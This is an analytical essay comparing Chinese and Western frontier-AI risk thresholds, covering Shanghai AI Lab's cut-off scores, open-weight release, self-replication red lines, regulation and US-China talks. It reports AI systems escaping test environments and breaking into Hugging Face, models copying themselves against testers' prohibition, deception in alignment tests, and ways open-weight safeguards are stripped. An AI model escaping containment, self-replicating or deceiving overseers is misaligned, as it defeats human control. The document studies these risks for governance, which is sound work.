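In February 2026 the laboratory published version 1.5 of the test report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026), which covers tests of 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2. It updates five areas but not biology and chemistry or collusion. The new overview table no longer assigns a zone to each area, which makes it harder to tell whether the risk has moved closer to a line.

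The number of scenarios for autonomous cyberattacks rose from 15 to 32. On the hacking challenges, models quickly solved tasks of low to medium difficulty but consistently failed those that required long planning, and they rarely recovered from a mistake. Newer reasoning models were significantly more persuasive than earlier ones, this time in conversations with other models. The team also trained models to resist persuasion, which cut the shift in their opinions by up to 62% without reducing their general abilities.

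Two other findings show how a model can become less safe after testing. When 1–5% of the examples used for further training were flawed, models became dishonest on unrelated subjects too. Agents that stored memories and built their own tools could also pick up unsafe shortcuts, and reminders to act safely gave only superficial protection. Taking part in Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, did not seem to make agents less safe. If small changes after release can alter a model's behavior this much, a zone assigned at release may soon be out of date. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain.

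Liu and colleagues stopped testing on January 31, 2026, months before OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity. The limits they found in models' hacking ability are therefore weak evidence of what the strongest models can do now.

### Where the cut-offs come from

If a yellow line represents a threat scenario, its cut-off should follow from that scenario. The laboratory should be able to explain, for example, why an attacker becomes much more dangerous with a model that solves 40% of the hacking challenges than with one that solves 30%. It offers no such explanation for cyber offense or persuasion. It says only that it based the cut-offs on its "empirical evaluation", which means it proposed them after seeing the scores and so lost much of the benefit of setting a threshold in advance.

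The results depend on the safety-score cut-offs, which are round numbers that range from 0.4 to 0.8 across areas. If the laboratory had used 0.8 for the hacking challenges, as it did for uncontrolled AI research, four models would have been in the yellow zone instead of none. With a persuasion cut-off of 50% instead of 60%, four of the nine models that talked to people would have crossed the line instead of one.

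The points system for autonomous attacks has a similar problem. Single flaws account for 30% of the points and the full attack chain for 20%. A model that exploited all the single flaws and completed the chain would have a safety score of exactly 0.5, and it would stay green because only a lower score crosses the line. Completing the chain is the part of the test closest to the scenario that worries the laboratory, in which an AI system carries out a whole attack by itself. A cut-off based on that scenario could simply have been completion of the chain.

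The laboratory comes closer to deriving its cut-offs in biology. Its cut-off for correcting laboratory procedures is the average expert error rate on two tests. The laboratory reasons that expert-level advice could help less skilled people through the stage of building a weapon at which they would otherwise fail. The cut-off for dangerous biological knowledge is less convincing. It is the average of the error rates on two knowledge tests and the refusal rates on two sets of harmful requests. The laboratory used the experts' 39.5% error rate on the first test, an assumed 20% on the second and a minimum refusal rate of 80% for each set, which gives about 55%.

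An average score can hide large differences between its parts. With extended reasoning switched on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 90% and 96% of the harmful requests, well above the minimum, but it has so much dangerous knowledge that it still scores only 53% and crosses the line. A model that had no dangerous knowledge and refused nothing would also cross it, with a score of 50%. That model could hardly help anyone make a weapon, so it would need very different safeguards from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, if any.

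In the laboratory's defense, a first round of tests needs some cut-offs, and nobody has yet derived any for these risks from a full threat model. Publishing the cut-offs also lets outsiders do calculations like the ones above. If the laboratory keeps the same cut-offs for later models, they will become thresholds set in advance. The laboratory also acknowledges their limits, calling its biological and chemical lines "practical only as a preliminary reference" and asking for in-depth threat modeling to set better ones.

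The scores give even less support to the finding that no model crossed a red line. Shanghai AI Lab acknowledges that its current methods cannot properly test the red lines for cyber offense, persuasion, deception and AI research. It wants more realistic trials and, in most of these areas, expert judgment. The conclusion was still reasonable for cyber offense in July 2025, because models that could not get through a small test network were unlikely to be able to destroy real infrastructure. The persuasion test gives no similar reassurance, because one short conversation per topic reveals little about how a model could affect public opinion over months.

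## Where the Chinese and Western approaches part

Western companies, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI all start with what a model can do, while TC260 starts with where people use it. The first disagreement is therefore partly between Chinese bodies.

### Grading the use or the model

Open-weight models are the hardest case for both methods because nobody can list their uses in advance. Once a developer publishes the weights, hospitals, banks and criminals can all run the model, alter it and pass it on.

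One argument for grading each use as it arises, as TC260 does, is that a hospital knows what it wants the model to do and how many patients depend on it, while the developer can only guess. A single strict grade for the model would also hold back people who use it well. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped their test environment broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Hugging Face analyzed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, after finding more restricted American models less useful, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

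This method relies on users to grade their own use, which criminals will not do. In version 3.0 of its framework, TC260 warns that people may remove or bypass an open model's safeguards and that nobody can repair every copy at once. It also criticizes closed models because their makers set the safety rules alone and outsiders can audit little.

Concordia AI and Z.AI itself make the opposing case. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) adapt version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework, published in July 2026, to models that anyone can download. They keep its red and yellow lines but argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing them at a lower level of ability than a model the developer hosts.

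For example, suppose 100 people try to misuse a hosted model and its safeguards stop all but five. If the developer publishes the weights and someone strips out the safeguards, all 100 succeed. The expected harm would then stay the same only if each success did a twentieth of the damage, or even less if more people tried once the weights were public.

The developer must therefore test the most dangerous version of its model that others could make. Tse and colleagues want developers to attack their own models before release, for example by training them further to do harmful tasks. They note that some methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge fail after further training on as few as ten unrelated examples. Removing dangerous material from the initial training data works better, although a user can still supply it later through a search tool. Few people have the skill and computing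 power to alter the largest models, but one capable team can publish an unsafe version for everyone else.

Under the framework, a developer may publish the weights of a model rated green. A yellow model gets a staged or restricted release, and a red model is not released until the developer has reassessed it. Z.AI staged its release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through Z.AI's service, and Z.AI published the weights last. However, the framework is guidance and contains no pledge by Z.AI to follow it.

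Tse and colleagues also add societal resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, as a fourth element of E-T-C analysis. The same model might then be acceptable in a country whose DNA suppliers screen orders and unacceptable in one where they don't. Judging acceptability country by country makes sense for a hosted service that a company can limit to certain countries. But published weights reach every country at once, so the developer would have to plan for the least prepared one. Tse and colleagues don't say whether developers should do this.

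On this question, the Shanghai framework takes the same approach as the Western companies rather than TC260's. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the framework's red line for biology as "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", which is close to Google DeepMind's threshold for help with weapons. Like Google DeepMind, Tse and colleagues also consider what other models already offer, since a model that merely matches cheap existing tools adds little risk. But they warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, even if each looks acceptable alone.

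The case for testing a model's abilities is stronger for open-weight models, because after release no one can make a decision that applies to every copy. A hospital that uses the model should still grade the risk of its own use. Good incident records would help compare the two methods by showing how many serious harms involved a dangerous skill that testers could have found before release, and how many were ordinary errors in a sensitive setting. These records will be hardest to compile for open-weight models, because their developers cannot see how people use them.

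### When a model has crossed a line

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai said that existing AI models had already crossed the red line on self-replication. Seven months later, Liu and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory reported that none of the models they tested had crossed any red line. Both can be right, because "red line" has more than one meaning. The 2024 Beijing statement prohibits AI systems from having the ability to copy themselves without human approval and help, while a red line in the Shanghai framework is an outcome that must not happen.

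The laboratory's own trials from July 2025 would support either verdict. The four definitions below are illustrations, from the loosest to the strictest.

| A model crosses the line if it... | Result in the Shanghai trials |
|---|---|
| can launch a copy of itself when it has the tools | Crossed by several models, including Claude models, in all ten trials |
| launches more copies than its task requires, without an instruction to copy itself | Crossed by Qwen-2.5-72B and QwQ-32B in all ten trials |
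| copies itself although the testers have forbidden it to use the computers | Crossed by o4-mini in two of ten trials |
| spreads to outside computers and people cannot stop it | Not tested |

A laboratory can check the loosest definition safely and early, but that definition would also cover a model that adds a copy only to handle heavy traffic. The strictest definition describes a real catastrophe, and a developer that waited for proof of it would act too late. The Shanghai framework addresses this by putting a yellow line before the red one, so the dispute with Fudan is partly about which of the two lines should be called "red".

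Models have since come closer to meeting the strictest definition. The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face are one example. Another is Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026, according to The Straits Times. Testers can no longer assume that a model will stay in its test environment, but the definition also requires the model to copy itself and resist removal.

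Chinese and Western developers also differ in how much they rely on numbers. Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes cut-off scores, which outsiders can check even though the laboratory can't fully justify them. Western companies rely more on judgment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve company policies, none of them Chinese, against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

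The companies can reply that a poorly chosen number is worse than an honest judgment. Anthropic's models passed its quick biology tests, but passing did not show that they were dangerous, and a fixed score would have hidden that doubt. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, experts who met in London in December 2025 warned that any limit on self-improvement will look arbitrary, because AI systems already help to train other AI systems and their share of the work can grow gradually. Several participants also feared that if companies insist on "quantifiable evidence" before they act, nobody will address harms that build up slowly.

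A developer can combine judgment with numbers by writing down the harmful outcome, the trial and the passing score before it sees any results. For misuse, one of the trials discussed in London would compare people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working alone. For self-replication, Fudan and Shanghai AI Laboratory could agree on a definition and run each other's trials on the same models. If they still disagreed, they would be disagreeing about how much risk to accept, which tests can't settle.

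### Who acts when a model crosses a line

China has the most direct binding control over AI services. Interim measures in force since August 2023 require companies to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the CAC if they offer the Chinese public generative AI services that could sway public opinion. A regulator can therefore keep a service off the market. The measures do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so they can fail to cover dangers that arise in the laboratory.

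The two approaches also differ in their main target. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), a newsletter from an American policy group, argues that Chinese developers usually worry less about capability thresholds than about breaking rules on politically sensitive content, which could ruin their business. A planned government benchmark is consistent with this. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that an institute under China's industry ministry wants to test models for content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Weapons and loss of control are not among these six headings, though they may appear among the 31 specific risks beneath them.

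The Cyberspace Administration of China came closer to addressing catastrophic risk in May 2026, when it and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents. They told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior, and named "operational loss of control" as a danger. According to The Straits Times, Chinese standards also let developers commission outside safety assessments, but China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, as Anthropic has.

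The European Union and California address catastrophic risk more directly but leave more of the decision to companies. The EU's AI Act binds developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk (risk of large-scale harm). These developers can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Under the Code's Measure 4.1, quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), signatories set "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk". Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a developer signs. Developers must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator sees them even if they are not public.

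California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by scale, as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and covers models they use only internally. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and the state checks their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar rules.

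California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The sum is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The rule also gives companies a reason to promise less, since vague commitments are hard to break. Still, the laws seem to have had some effect. Five American companies published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

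#### A company that stopped itself

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

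This is good evidence that a company can put safety ahead of a launch without a regulator's order. It is weaker evidence that published thresholds work, because OpenAI's mainly concern dangerous abilities, while the reported problems concerned the model's conduct. OpenAI seems to have applied an internal standard, which outsiders could not have used to predict the decision or to object if the company had gone ahead with the launch.

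Western governments do not always leave the decision to companies either. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its public release, citing national security. The Future of Life Institute reports that the department used an export-control directive, so it did not need a law on AI thresholds.

#### What Chinese developers publish

The Summer 2026 edition of the Index covers three Chinese developers: Z.AI, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. None had published a safety framework by June 3, 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence, so none had published thresholds in one. A panel of seven experts gave these grades, with the overall score out of 4.3:

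| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.AI | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The Chinese companies score poorly, but the American company xAI scores below two of them, and the French company Mistral comes last. Companies also earn points on the Index for disclosure, which disadvantages those that answer mainly to a regulator in private. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results, according to SCSP. Z.AI, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the safety commitments made at the Seoul summit in 2024, and other Chinese firms later joined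 a domestic pledge. The panel nevertheless described relying wholly on government guidance as "complete passivity".

Western companies also fall short. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve policies they assessed between 8% and 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall isn't due to missing science. The Future of Life Institute found that by mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own.

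China's regulator, the CAC, can stop a service but has concentrated on content, while the West has policies on catastrophic risk that companies can mostly rewrite. If the CAC publicly refused to register a model because of a dangerous ability, that would be strong evidence that the Chinese arrangement works. The equivalent in California would be a fine against a developer that released a model after it had crossed the developer's own threshold.

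### Whether states should agree on the lines

Competition is the main argument for an agreement. A company that stops alone may be overtaken by a less careful rival, and a country may fear the same. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under identical terms that others can verify. Future of Life Institute points out that the companies have not defined what would start or end such a pause. The experts in London also considered coordination between the United States and China a prerequisite for any universal red line on loss of control.

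Beijing rejected the American version of this idea in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a coordinated slowdown in an essay that also described AI as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes. Lim (2026) reports in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded on September 14 by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Lim attributes this response to Beijing's desire for an equal part in setting the standards.

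The Chinese government takes the danger seriously. In July, President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". The day before Guo spoke, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk. He started with threats to political security, such as fake videos of senior leaders, and also warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) covers both the essay and China's rejection of the US calls. The two are consistent if Beijing regards American AI as one of the risks, because a slowdown on American terms might leave that risk in place.

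A country that is behind in AI should prefer a shared red line to a shared pause, and the leader should prefer the reverse. Suppose an American laboratory is six months ahead of a Chinese one. If both stop for a year, the American laboratory is still six months ahead when they restart. If both instead agree not to exceed a certain level of capability until they can prove it safe, the American laboratory reaches that level first and has to wait while the Chinese one catches up. Beijing's rejection of a slowdown is therefore weak evidence of whether it would accept a red line.

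The US government did not want a slowdown either. President Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China. According to SCSP, when he and Xi met in Washington later in September, they agreed on a dialogue about advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither side agreed to slow down. After the two met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that no written statement from the talks included this.

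"Human control" is easy to endorse because it is so vague. SCSP asks whose control Xi means, since the Communist Party's control over information differs from people's ability to shut down a model. A usable red line would have to specify, for example, that an operator can stop a system within a minute without the system interfering. Even then, governments might exempt their own military programs, which The Future Society lists among the obstacles to red lines.

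China would rather negotiate such rules in a wider forum. In version 3.0, TC260 calls for countries to align their standards and gives a leading role to the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. A broad forum would give smaller countries a voice, but the two governments whose companies build most of the strongest models could move faster alone. Their incident channel offers an early test, because to use it they must decide which events to report. If they agreed to report a model's escape from a test environment, that would be a first shared threshold, though crossing it would only require a phone call.
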